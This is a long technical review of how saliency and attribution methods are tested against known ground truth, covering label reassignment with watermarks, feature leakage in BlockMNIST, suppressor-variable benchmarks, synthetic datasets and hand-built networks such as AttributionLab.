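In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with a random pair of similar species and a random type of alteration. They set r to 0.5 and altered only the images that were positive after reassignment. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% test accuracy. They computed saliency maps for these networks with the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP.

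The expected Attr% was near 100%, but no method reached this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would get 40%, so SHAP closed about half of the gap between a random map and a perfect one. Its results also varied greatly with the type of alteration, which would make it hard to trust on a dataset with an unknown artefact.

SHAP may have led partly because Zhou and colleagues used the entire test set as its reference, and about half of those images had the alteration. Comparing an image with this set could therefore reveal a missing watermark, whereas a method that only hides parts of the image would have little to hide in that case.

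### Missing watermarks and faint artefacts

The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the networks learned to detect the watermark and predict "negative" without it. LIME can hide a watermark and record the change in the output, but hiding a patch of an unmarked image doesn't create a watermark. A user who examines a negative prediction may therefore get a map that highlights the bird, although the bird didn't affect the prediction.

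Attr% probably makes this problem look worse than it is, because it ignores the overall size of the scores. If nothing that LIME hides in an unmarked image has much effect, its scores will all be close to zero, as they should be. But Attr% divides by the total score, so it measures where these small scores fall.

Zhou and colleagues also followed the networks during training. As test accuracy rises above 50%, a network must rely more on the artefact, so Attr% should rise too. The rise was clearest for SHAP with watermarks. For other methods and alterations, it was slight or hidden in noise, so a user couldn't have told from the maps that the network was relying more on the artefact.

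Another 100 training runs varied the visibility of the artefacts while keeping the regions the same. For example, the watermark's font size ranged from 7 to 15 pixels. If a network uses a faint artefact to make nearly all its decisions, a map should highlight it as strongly as an obvious one. SHAP gave more credit to larger watermarks, so it was less useful for small ones. The other combinations showed no consistent trend, and their scores weren't reliably high at any level. Faint artefacts matter most in practice, since people can find obvious ones by looking at the images.

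### The Shapley bound

When r is above 0.5, the original features become useful again, and a correct map may give them some credit. Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value to work out how much. They treat the altered features M and the original features O as two players whose payoff is the model's accuracy. Write a(M) for the accuracy with M alone, a(O) with O alone, a(∅) with neither and a(M, O) with both. M can join before or after O, and its Shapley value is the average gain in the two cases:

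v(M) = ½ [a(M) − a(∅) + a(M, O) − a(O)]  
v(O) = ½ [a(O) − a(∅) + a(M, O) − a(M)]

With two equally common labels, a(∅) is 0.5. For a model with accuracy p, a(M, O) is p. Zhou and colleagues argue that a(M) is also p, because the altered features always match the label. The two values then add up to p − 0.5, and the share that belongs to M is

v(M)/(v(M) + v(O)) = (2p − 0.5 − a(O))/(2p − 1)

The original features can't give an accuracy above r, so a(O) is at most r. For a nearly perfect model, with p close to 1, M's share is therefore at least 1.5 − r. This share must be 100% at r = 0.5, at least 70% at r = 0.8 and at least 50% at r = 1.

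Zhou and colleagues compared this bound with the maps of 120 networks, using six values of r from 0.5 to 1. Half of the networks had to separate similar species and half very different ones, such as common terns and fish crows. All reached above 95% accuracy. With watermarks, SHAP's Attr% fell clearly as r rose, as expected. The gradient also followed the predicted range, but only on images with the watermark. With the other four alterations, no method showed the expected trend, including SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

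These violations are weaker evidence against the maps than they seem. To find a(M), Zhou and colleagues imagine that the model can't tell apart images with identical altered regions, so they compare its answer for one such image with the label of another. If a model is accurate, this swap doesn't lower its accuracy, even if it never uses the watermark, because the images share a label. Suppose r = 1 and a network separates terns from crows perfectly by their shape. The bound gives the watermark at least half of the credit, whereas a faithful map would give it none. Zhou and colleagues call the value of a(M) counterintuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable.

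A network may be unlikely to ignore such an easy clue. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a small network that can learn either a complicated rule or a simple shortcut. It proves that the shortcut eventually dominates and suppresses the rule when the shortcut's correlation with the label is as strong as possible. That result concerns one artificial task, though. How strongly real networks rely on a shortcut depends on its type, as Dembinsky and colleagues found with patches, backgrounds and tints.

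The bound and Attr% are also mismatched. Shapley values can be negative, so the values of single pixels can cancel within a group. Suppose SHAP gives the pixels in the region a total of 6, all positive, and gives two pixels outside it 3 and −3. Summing the values by group gives the region all of the credit. Attr% sums absolute values instead, so it gives the region only 6/12 = 50%. The bound also divides up accuracy over many images, while a SHAP map divides up the output for one image. SHAP could therefore approximate its own Shapley values perfectly and still violate the bound.

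### Articles in beer reviews

For text, Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews positive or negative. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so that only the articles predicted the label.

They trained a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, with an attention layer on top. It reached an accuracy above 97%. If attention weights were a faithful saliency map, nearly all of the weight should have been on the articles. The articles received 8.6%, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

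A harder version includes decoys. Zhou and colleagues split each review in the middle and changed the articles in one half according to the label. In the other half, they changed all articles to one that they chose at random, regardless of the label. Zhou (2023), in *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models*, gives the averages over 11 training runs:

| Position of the decisive articles | Attention on decisive articles | Their share of words | Attention on decoys | Decoys' share of words |
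|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3% | 7.9% | – | – |
| First half | 15.9% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Second half | 12.0% | 3.8% | 12.6% | 4.1% |

When the decisive articles were in the second half, they received slightly less attention than the decoys. The 15.9% in the middle row is also misleading, because its standard deviation was 25.7 points. In one run, the network put almost all its attention on the decisive articles, and one such run among eleven would account for most of the spread. Someone who saw only that run would have concluded that attention works very well.

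These results are good evidence against reading attention weights as the importance of words, but they don't mean that the network's evidence came from elsewhere. The attention layer works on the LSTM's internal states. After the LSTM reads "the beer", its state at "beer" can contain information about "the", so the network can attend to "beer" and still base its answer on "the".

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, in which a selector picks some of the words and a classifier sees only those. They trained the selector either with reinforcement learning or by replacing the yes-or-no choice of each word with a continuous approximation. Without decoys, both kinds of selector found the articles almost perfectly when they selected between 7% and 15% of the words. The one exception was a continuous model with the lowest selection rate, which mostly picked the first few words of each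 review, some of which were articles.

With decoys, the selected words were still almost all articles, but the models missed some decisive ones and picked decoys instead, particularly after reinforcement learning. A reader would wrongly infer that the decoys influenced the answer. These models guarantee that the classifier receives only the selected words, but not that it uses all of them. A selector can also in principle encode the label in its choice of words, as L2X did with single pixels, though Zhou and colleagues report no sign of this in their experiments.

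### Right answers, varying scores

The guarantee concerns accuracy, while saliency maps usually explain a score. A network can be right every time because of the watermark and still let the bird influence its score. Suppose the score is

S = 10w + b

where w is 1 if there is a watermark and −1 if there isn't, and b is a number between −3 and 3 that depends on the bird. The network answers "positive" if S is above zero. It is always right, because b can never outweigh the watermark. For an image with w = 1 and b = 3, however, a map that divides the score of 13 correctly gives the watermark only 10/13, or 77%.

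Zhou and colleagues argue that features outside the region can account for no more than the 5% of answers that are wrong, so it is reasonable to require an Attr% near 100%. This argument leaves out changes in the score that don't alter the answer. An experimenter could measure such changes by keeping the watermark and swapping the bird.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence a particular model. They consider a map correct if it matches the features that influence the model, and they measure that influence by changing part of the input and recording the change in the model's output. Label reassignment falls between the two. The experimenter decides which feature predicts the label, and high accuracy proves that the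 model uses it. But accuracy doesn't show how much the rest of the image affects the score.

Even with random labels, a model may still depend somewhat on the rest of the image, because it can lower its training error by memorising individual photographs together with their labels. *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (2023) studies inputs that combine a useful part, such as a cat, with an unrelated part, such as its background. A trained model may memorise the background and predict the original image's label when the same background appears with a different cat. After label reassignment, the bird is the unrelated part that a model may memorise.

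The effect is probably small in the successful networks. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) compares a small convolutional network trained on clean labels with one trained with 10% of the labels flipped. With flipped labels, the network first learned the useful signal and later memorised more and more noise. With clean labels, it mainly learned the signal. The watermark predicts the reassigned labels perfectly, so they are clean labels for a network that has found it, even though they look random if only the birds are considered. Zhou and colleagues also computed Attr% on test images, which the networks could not have memorised. Measuring the effect directly would still be better than assuming it is zero.

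### Useful pixels outside the region

Zhou and colleagues' dimming experiment suggests that features outside the joint effective region can contribute to high performance, although the researchers also say that such features cannot. The edge of a photograph shows how bright it was originally, which helps in recognising that someone has dimmed the centre.

Suppose photographers take half of the pictures in sunlight, with a brightness of 3, and half in the shade, with a brightness of 2. Dimming lowers the centre's brightness by 1.

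| Light | New label | Brightness of centre | Brightness of edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Negative (not dimmed) | 3 | 3 |
| Sun | Positive (dimmed) | 2 | 3 |
| Shade | Negative (not dimmed) | 2 | 2 |
| Shade | Positive (dimmed) | 1 | 2 |

A model given only the edge is right 50% of the time, because the edge alone gives no information about the label, and one given only the centre is right 75% of the time, because a brightness of 2 can occur with either label. A model that subtracts one from the other is always right. The edge is therefore a suppressor variable, like the channel that records only the heartbeat.

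A model with high accuracy must still use the centre, but it also uses the edge, so a faithful map should highlight both. The Shapley bound also fails here. With a(∅) = 0.5, a(M) = 0.75, a(O) = 0.5 and a(M, O) = 1, the centre's Shapley value is 0.375 and the edge's is 0.125. The centre's share is therefore 75%, below the bound of 100% for r = 0.5. The mistake is to assume that the altered region alone is enough for full accuracy.

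Real photographs contain more clues than this. Zhou and colleagues dimmed the centre gradually, so the pattern of dimming alone may be recognisable. But a network could make a similar comparison for blur, because a sharp centre suggests that a soft background isn't due to poor focus. A watermark requires no such comparison, and SHAP also behaved most as expected on watermarks. Some of the low scores for the other alterations may therefore come from correct maps.

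The same problem affects another rule that Zhou and colleagues propose. If a feature has no relation to the label, such as a white border on randomly chosen images, they expect methods that explain a model's performance to attribute less to it as accuracy rises. That seems right for the border, which is also unrelated to everything else in the image, but it would be wrong for the edge in the brightness example.

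Haufe and colleagues, who regard crediting suppressors as a defect, would accept the rule more broadly. They point out that changing a suppressor can change a model's output without affecting the real outcome, so a suppressor is a poor guide for action. Wilming and colleagues add that showing only the top-ranked features doesn't generally exclude suppressors. But an engineer who wants to know what a network relies on needs to learn about the edge, because the network may fail on photographs with unusual lighting there.

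### What the region hides

The joint effective region shows where the useful information is, but not which pixels in it the network uses. In *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a network was supposed to use objects both in the centre and at the edge of an image, but it ignored those in the centre and reached 100% accuracy with the objects at the edge alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designing the data isn't enough to know the correct map, so they set the network's weights by hand. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, likewise trust correct maps derived from synthetic data only when the model is handcrafted too.

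This objection is less damaging to Attr% than to measures that require a map to highlight every planted feature, such as recall, the share of decisive words that a rationale includes. If the region includes both the centre and the edge, a correct map gets 100% on Attr% whichever the network uses. But a beer review may contain eight articles, each of which reveals the label. A network can use only the first, and a correct rationale would then have low recall.

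But a wrong map can also score well when the region is large. The dimmed circle is in the centre of the photograph, where the bird usually is, so a map that outlines the bird and misses the dimming can get a high Attr%. Comparing it with a random map doesn't reveal the mistake. A better control would be the map of a network trained on the same photographs without any dimming. If that map had as much of its attribution in the circle, a high score would be weak evidence that the method had found the artefact.

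### Later tests on text

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) applies label reassignment to film-review sentences and a RoBERTa classifier. It makes the new labels completely random, then changes the text in one of three ways. It adds a word such as "terrible" or "excellent" at the beginning or end, adds a whole sentence in either place, or replaces common words throughout, for example changing every "he" or "she" to "he" for one label and "she" for the other. For a text with k planted words, the table shows what share of them each method ranked in its top k.

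| Method | Word added | Sentence added | Common words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 6% | 25% | 27% |
| Gradient | 91% | 70% | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 82% | 60% | 49% |
| LIME | 100% | 72% | 63% |
| SHAP | 98% | 61% | 65% |
| Occlusion | 100% | 72% | 40% |

Most methods found a single added word almost every time, but all of them had trouble with sentences and replacements. Some of this trouble may come from how the methods were scored. If the added sentence is "Surely recommend it!", the classifier may use only "recommend", and a correct map would then leave out the rest. Occlusion also has a problem with replacements, which affect 27% of the words on average, because hiding one of many words that all reveal the label should hardly change the output.

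Another drawback of reassigning all labels at random is that the resulting network no longer does the original task. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoid this by keeping the original texts and labels and adding 20% more examples, in which made-up words alone determine the label. The label may depend on one word, on whether a second word is also present, or on the order of two words. For the more complex shortcuts, they also put one of the made-up words into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so the network couldn't succeed by detecting that word alone.

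Each network trained with the shortcut had to classify new examples containing it almost perfectly, and a network trained only on the original texts had to do no better than chance on the same examples. The networks trained with the shortcut scored at least 99.7%, and those trained without it scored 50%. Training with the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points, so these networks could still judge sentiment or detect insults while also using the shortcut.

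That makes them more like a real network with an unnoticed artefact. It also makes the correct map less certain, because a network's understanding of sentiment may influence the score even when the shortcut determines the answer. Bastings and colleagues tried test examples in which the shortcut contradicted the original label and got very similar results, which suggests the influence was small. They also found that configuration details, such as the reference text for Integrated Gradients, could change a method's performance considerably. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts.

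*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses networks with a backdoor, a planted trigger that changes the prediction. It sets conditions under which the trigger alone can explain the change. It also warns that class information can leak if the benchmark restores parts of an image according to a saliency map.

### A dry run before the real analysis

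Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before using an attribution method on the model they care about. Developers train other models that are guaranteed to use certain known features, then check that the method highlights those features. This takes little extra work, since it needs only new labels, a simple alteration and an ordinary training run.

A method that misses a bright watermark when the network has no other feature to use is a poor choice for finding unknown artefacts, provided that the measure is fair to the method. Success is harder to generalise from. SHAP's results with watermarks didn't carry over to blur or colour shifts, and finding an added word didn't mean that a method could find replaced pronouns. The network trained with a planted feature also differs from the network under examination, which may combine dozens of weak clues.

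Developers may not think to plant some of the artefacts that occur naturally. Serena Booth, one of the four researchers, told MIT News that a network might pick up something people can't see, such as the resolution of an image. Resolution has no location, so the joint effective region would be the whole image and every map would get an Attr% of 100%. For artefacts that do have a location, Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to plant more realistic features. Developers could also plant several kinds of feature in separate dry runs, and include networks that don't use the planted feature to see how often a method gives a false alarm.

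## Synthetic data with a known rule

Label reassignment starts from real photographs or reviews, which contain patterns that nobody has listed. Researchers who generate every image from a formula know all the patterns, so they can say exactly which pixels carry information about the label. They can also produce as many new examples as they like. But the rule behind the data doesn't determine what a network learns. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a network that distinguishes squares from circles with 100% accuracy might recognise a square by its whole outline, its straight sides or only its corners, and each would require a different saliency map.

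### A digit and an empty block

Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST to find out why gradients did so badly in their DiffROAR test. Each image has two 28 × 28 pixel blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the null block, contains a square with diagonal lines and is unrelated to the label.

The networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blanking the whole null block left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks evidently based their answers on the digit. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

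Shah and colleagues suspected feature leakage, their term for when the gradient for one image also marks places where the useful feature appears in other images. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit was always on top. The gradients of ordinary networks trained on this version highlighted only the digit. These networks had also learned to rely on the digit's position, since their accuracy fell to about 55% when the digit was at the bottom.

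Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad and occlusion also highlighted the null block, so the problem isn't specific to gradients. They no longer highlighted it when the digit had a fixed position or the network was adversarially trained.

### Why gradients mark empty positions

A small example shows how leakage arises. Suppose an input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1, which is also the label, and all the others are 0. A network could add up the first five numbers, or it could ignore any number between −0.5 and 0.5 and add up only the amounts beyond those limits. Both rules are always right. The table compares them for an input with the label 1.

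| Rule | Score | Gradient at the label's position | Gradient at the other four | Score after the worst change of 0.35 per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.75 |
| Sum beyond ±0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |

The plain sum gives a larger score for weights of the same size, and ordinary training favours larger scores. Its gradient is the same at all five positions because a 1 could have appeared at any of them. Adversarial training favours the thresholded sum because small changes at five positions can reverse the plain sum's result but not the thresholded sum's.

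Shah and colleagues prove a more general result. Their inputs have d blocks of numbers, and one of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains the signal. The rest is noise of size η. They consider a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width. If its training converges, earlier work shows that it converges to a max-margin classifier, which makes the lowest score for a correct answer as high as possible for a given size of weights. The theorem states that if η < 1/(10d), there is a max-margin classifier for which

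‖gradient in block j‖ = c > 0 for j ≤ d/2, and 0 for j > d/2

The gradient therefore identifies which half of the input can contain a signal, but not which block contains it. The theorem proves that such a classifier exists, but doesn't guarantee that training will always find it. In an experiment with the ten-number example, an ordinary network with 10,000 hidden units had equal gradients at all five positions. The gradient of a network adversarially trained to withstand changes of up to 0.35 highlighted only the position with the label.

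Whether the leaked gradient is an error is debatable. Changing any of the five numbers would change the plain sum, and a gradient is only meant to measure that kind of effect. The empty corner that Grad-CAM highlighted in Birchfield's experiment raises the same issue. Shah and colleagues accept that the leakage is natural in hindsight, but point out that a reader would take the map to mean the null block mattered to this prediction.

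The theorem also doesn't extend to every method. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero would give the four empty positions a score of zero, because their values don't differ from the reference. Integrated Gradients fails on BlockMNIST, where the null block contains lines. The result for occlusion is harder to attribute to the method's definition, because occlusion measures the effect of covering part of the image. The null block probably affects the network's score a little, even though it almost never changes the answer.

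The position of objects also varies between photographs, so leakage may explain why pixels with small gradients were sometimes more informative than those with large ones in the DiffROAR test. BlockMNIST shows that leakage can cause this, but not how much of the effect in photographs it explains.

### Images with suppressor pixels

In BlockMNIST, the two blocks are unrelated apart from their positions. Haufe's group has built benchmarks in which the useless pixels help a model cancel noise in the useful ones. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* uses images of 8 × 8 pixels, generated as

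x = λ₁·a·y + λ₂·d·ρ + λ₃·η

where y is the label (1 or −1), ρ is a random disturbance and η is further noise. The pattern a determines which pixels contain the label, and d determines which contain the disturbance.

| Corner of the image | Label | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left | Yes | Yes |
| Lower left | Yes | No |
| Upper right | No | Yes |

A linear classifier can use the upper right corner to subtract the disturbance from the upper left one. But the benchmark counts any credit for the right half as a mistake, because those pixels are unrelated to the label. It scores a map by its AUC, which here is the probability that a random pixel with label information ranks above a random pixel without it.

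The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost perfect, but LIME scored only about 0.6. So did permutation importance, which shuffles one pixel's values between images and measures how much worse the model performs. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. The best methods used the covariance between each pixel and the model's output and scored close to 1. Permutation importance assigned much more importance to the upper right corner, which contains only the disturbance, than to the lower left corner, which contains only the label.

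Wilming and colleagues derived exact formulas for such scores in a two-feature example. The first feature, x₁, is the label plus noise, and the second, x₂, is only noise. The next table applies their formulas to noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Removal without retraining (rise in squared error) | 1.02 | 0.25 |
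| Permutation (rise in squared error) | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Covariance with the output | Positive | 0 |

The gradient gives the suppressor, x₂, as high a score as the informative feature. Removal gives x₂ a quarter of the informative feature's score, and x₂ deserves some credit because the classifier's accuracy falls from 96.9% to 86.8% without it. A map that gives x₂ a score of zero is perfect on the suppressor benchmark, but it would score lower on a removal test because it ranks x₂ no higher than a feature the model ignores.

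Even a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations gives credit to the suppressor, and its score for x₂ also depends on the value of x₁.

### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the idea to non-linear problems. They drew tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, on images of 64 × 64 pixels. The network has to solve one of four problems:

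- In the linear problem, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other.
- The multiplicative problem uses the same shapes and positions, but the shape weakens the background inside its outline instead of being added to it.
- In the third problem, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR problem, every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match.

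Each problem comes with three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing creates suppressors because it makes the noise in a pixel next to a shape similar to the noise in a pixel inside it. Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each combination of problem and background. They tested 16 attribution methods on three kinds of model, using only models with at least 80% accuracy.

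For the linear and multiplicative problems, they count both positions as correct in every image, by the same reasoning as the joint effective region. One measure is the share of attribution on the correct pixels, much like Attr%. Another is based on the average distance the attribution would have to move to cover the correct pixels. The score is 1 minus that distance divided by the image's diagonal. A map that misses by nine pixels gets about 0.9, so this measure is lenient towards near misses.

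Popular methods often did not do significantly better than random maps or edge filters. Maps from different kinds of model also differed greatly, even for the same problem. Clark and colleagues warn that this invites misinterpretation, but the models may have used different pixels. A network could solve the linear problem by detecting only the T, and Clark and colleagues agree that a map of just the T would then be equally correct.

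The benchmark is still in use. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) combines it with brain scans that contain artificial lesions, whose irregular shapes and anatomical backgrounds are more realistic than tetrominoes. The paper also tunes each method's settings on separate images before the final test. This makes the comparison fairer, but if the tuning uses the known correct maps, people with real data won't be able to repeat the tuning.

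### Whether a map should show suppressors

The case against showing suppressors is that readers misunderstand them. *Scrutinizing XAI* describes a model that corrects a disease marker for sex, much like the model that corrects blood pressure for age. A clinician who sees sex highlighted may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease. One who knows that it doesn't may wrongly distrust the model.

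The researchers also object that a suppressor can't change alone in reality, as in the heartbeat example. They concede that knowing what influences the output can help with debugging, but consider it insufficient without knowledge of the data.

Under their definition, a map can score well while showing an auditor little about what a particular classifier relies on. In their linear benchmark, the covariance between each pixel and the *label* gives a nearly perfect map without requiring a model. PatternNet, one of the best methods, produced maps of single images that closely matched its average map and barely resembled the images themselves.

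The XOR problem also conflicts with the definition, which requires every important feature to be statistically related to the label by itself. The correct maps for XOR don't meet this requirement, although Clark and colleagues write that they do. In both classes, the T is bright half the time and dark half the time, so it gives 0 bits of information about the label, and so does the L. The two together provide the full 1 bit. The rule that excludes suppressors would therefore exclude every pixel that the XOR network needs. Clark and colleagues avoid this in practice by also accepting features related to the label "by construction", and *Scrutinizing XAI* acknowledges that non-linear problems will need a better definition.

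That paper also suggests highlighting only features that both influence the model and are related to the label. This would give a biologist a safer list of candidates, but it would leave the XOR map blank. It seems better to report the two properties separately, since the first is about the model and the second is about the data.

### Known distributions

Suppressors are difficult because features depend on each other, and SHAP faces the same difficulty when it has to replace missing features with plausible values. With real data, one can only estimate what a missing feature would be, given the others. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, present XAI-Bench, a collection of datasets for which the answer is known exactly. If two features follow a bell curve with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, then once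 x₂ is known

x₁ has mean r·x₂ and variance 1 − r²

A similar formula covers any number of features, so a program can draw the missing ones from the right distribution and calculate the Shapley values that SHAP only approximates.

The exact Shapley values still depend on how missing feature values are drawn. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, the features have a correlation of 0.5, and both equal 1. If missing values are drawn conditional on the other feature, x₁ gets a Shapley value of 0.75 and x₂ gets 0.25, because knowing x₂ helps to predict the output. If they are drawn independently, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Liu and colleagues recommend the independent version for questions about the model and the conditional version for questions about the data.

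The table shows Liu and colleagues' results for a small neural network and features with a correlation of 0.5. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that accounts for dependence between features. Higher is better in every column, including ROAR, which Liu and colleagues condense into a single score.

| Method | Correlation with exact Shapley values | Correlation with effect of removing each feature | ROAR score |
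|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.465 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.455 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.432 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.000 | 0.365 |
| Random | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.380 |

SHAPR's lead in the first column is expected because it estimates the quantity being measured. The ROAR scores have standard deviations of about 0.05, so they barely distinguish the methods. As the correlation between features rose, most methods did worse in the second column, and LIME's score fell by as much as 90%.

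Liu and colleagues also imitated a real wine dataset by generating 11 features with the same correlations as the real measurements and labelling each artificial wine according to the most similar real ones. Knowing the distribution exactly makes each test more precise, but the tests can still disagree. SHAPR again came closest to the exact Shapley values, at 0.945, but its ROAR score of 0.549 was worse than the 0.698 for random scores.

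### Rendered scenes

Computer-generated scenes look more like photographs than tables of numbers or noisy tetrominoes do, and the program that draws them can record which object every pixel belongs to. CLEVR-XAI, by Arras, Osman and Samek (2022), tests a network with questions about pictures of simple solid objects, such as the colour of a particular cube. The correct map covers the objects the question is about. Zhang and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that the network uses those objects as intended. A network may also need to use other parts of the picture, for example to check that no other cube fits the description.

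FunnyBirds, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), relies less on this assumption. Its cartoon-like birds consist of separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. The program that draws them can redraw a bird without its beak, and the change in the network's output shows how much the beak mattered. The experimenter compares the saliency map with this effect, so the test works even if the network ignores some of the parts that distinguish the species. Redrawing the bird also avoids the grey squares of an ordinary removal test.

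### Networks with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know the correct map without having to infer what a network had learned. They argue that designed data aren't enough, based on a network that ignored the objects in the centre of its images. The experiment used only one training image per class, and when shown only the central objects, the network classified one of two images correctly (50%). Still, this single example shows that a network can reach perfect accuracy without using every designed feature.

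In AttributionLab, they therefore chose the weights themselves. The main network receives an image with patches of several colours and reports which colour covers the most pixels. It first has to recognise exact colour values. Using only ReLU units, one can build a detector for the whole number N from a detector for numbers greater than i:

G(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))  
D(x, N) = ReLU(G(x, N − 1) − G(x, N))

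For N = 5, an input of 5 gives G(5, 4) = 1 and G(5, 5) = 0, so the detector outputs 1. An input of 6 gives 1 for both, so the detector outputs 0. Three such detectors, for red, green and blue, recognise a colour, and later layers count the matching pixels. The resulting network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, about half as many weights as a small ResNet.

Every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally, and the background doesn't matter. Pixels of the colour being explained are evidence for that colour, and pixels of competing colours are evidence against it. Zhang and colleagues scored maps by F₁, which combines the share of attribution on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels found, and required a score of at least 0.5.

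| Method | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Ignoring signs | Positive or negative pixels separately |
| LIME | With two ways of dividing the image into segments | With a third way |
| Integrated Gradients | With the true background as reference | With black as reference |
| Occlusion | With the true background as fill | With black as fill |
| Grad-CAM | Positive pixels only | – |

The background was almost black, with a brightness of 20 out of 255 in each colour channel. Even this small error in the reference made Integrated Gradients fail, because background pixels are certain to score zero only if they match the reference.

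DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour. Its maps for a network trained on photographs looked similar, although the correct maps for that network are unknown.

Because the correct map is known, AttributionLab can also evaluate removal tests. Zhang and colleagues added units that respond unpredictably to colours outside the designed set, as trained networks may do with unfamiliar images. They then compared each test's ranking of attribution methods with the ranking by F₁. (Sensitivity-N removes random groups of pixels and checks whether the effect matches their total attribution.)

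| Test | Correlation with predictable behaviour | Correlation with unpredictable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

This is direct evidence that distribution shift makes removal tests less accurate. But insertion was only moderately accurate even without the shift, so unfamiliar images aren't its only problem.

The network recognises one exact shade of orange and treats a shade one step darker as an unknown colour. Its output is therefore flat almost everywhere, with sudden steps. This makes it a difficult case for methods that use gradients, which could affect these results. Trained networks usually respond more gradually, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one.

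Lee and colleagues (2025) also build models by hand in *XAI-Units*, while Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2026) measure which features influence a trained network. Measuring avoids the need for a hand-built model, but it again requires choosing how to change the input.

### Matching brackets

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained networks on artificial languages meant to allow only one kind of solution. They tested methods that score pairs of symbols, since grammar depends on how symbols relate to each other.

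In the simplest language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are identical. A good method should give that pair the highest score. The table shows the pair's average rank, where 1 is the top and about 0.5 is chance, for each way of replacing a removed symbol.

| Method | Zeros | Symbols from valid strings | Symbols from invalid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation (removes both symbols) | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
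| Archipelago (keeps only both symbols) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Three of the four methods went from perfect to chance level or below, depending only on the replacement. The network was the same throughout.

The second language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, such as "([])". Jumelet and Zuidema made invalid strings by changing a single bracket. A valid string has as many opening as closing brackets of each type, and changing any one bracket upsets that balance, so a network could classify every string correctly by counting. Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a network with 100% accuracy must have learned the grammar, but it may not have learned which brackets belong together.

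The results suggest that the network had learned which brackets match. Group ablation scored a perfect 1.000 when it replaced each bracket with the same bracket of the other type. In "()()", a network that only counts would respond the same way whether one replaced the first bracket and its partner or the first bracket and the last, so the partner would not rank first as reliably.

### From small cases to large networks

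Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to RoBERTa, which they had trained to recognise grammatical English sentences. They checked how highly each method ranked the link between a word and the word it depends on grammatically.

| Method and replacement | Brackets | English |
|---|---|---|
| Group ablation, zeros | 0.684 | 0.702 |
| Group ablation, symbols or words sampled together | 0.938 | 0.491 |
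| Shapley interaction index, zeros | 0.555 | 0.746 |
| Shapley interaction index, symbols or words sampled together | 0.923 | 0.696 |

The replacement that worked better for brackets worked worse for English, so someone who had used the artificial language to choose a replacement for group ablation would have got chance-level results on English. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem and consider it unsolved. They also point out that the English scores may be low because RoBERTa relies less on these grammatical links than they assumed. Nobody knows what RoBERTa relies on, so we can't tell from the low scores which explanation is right.

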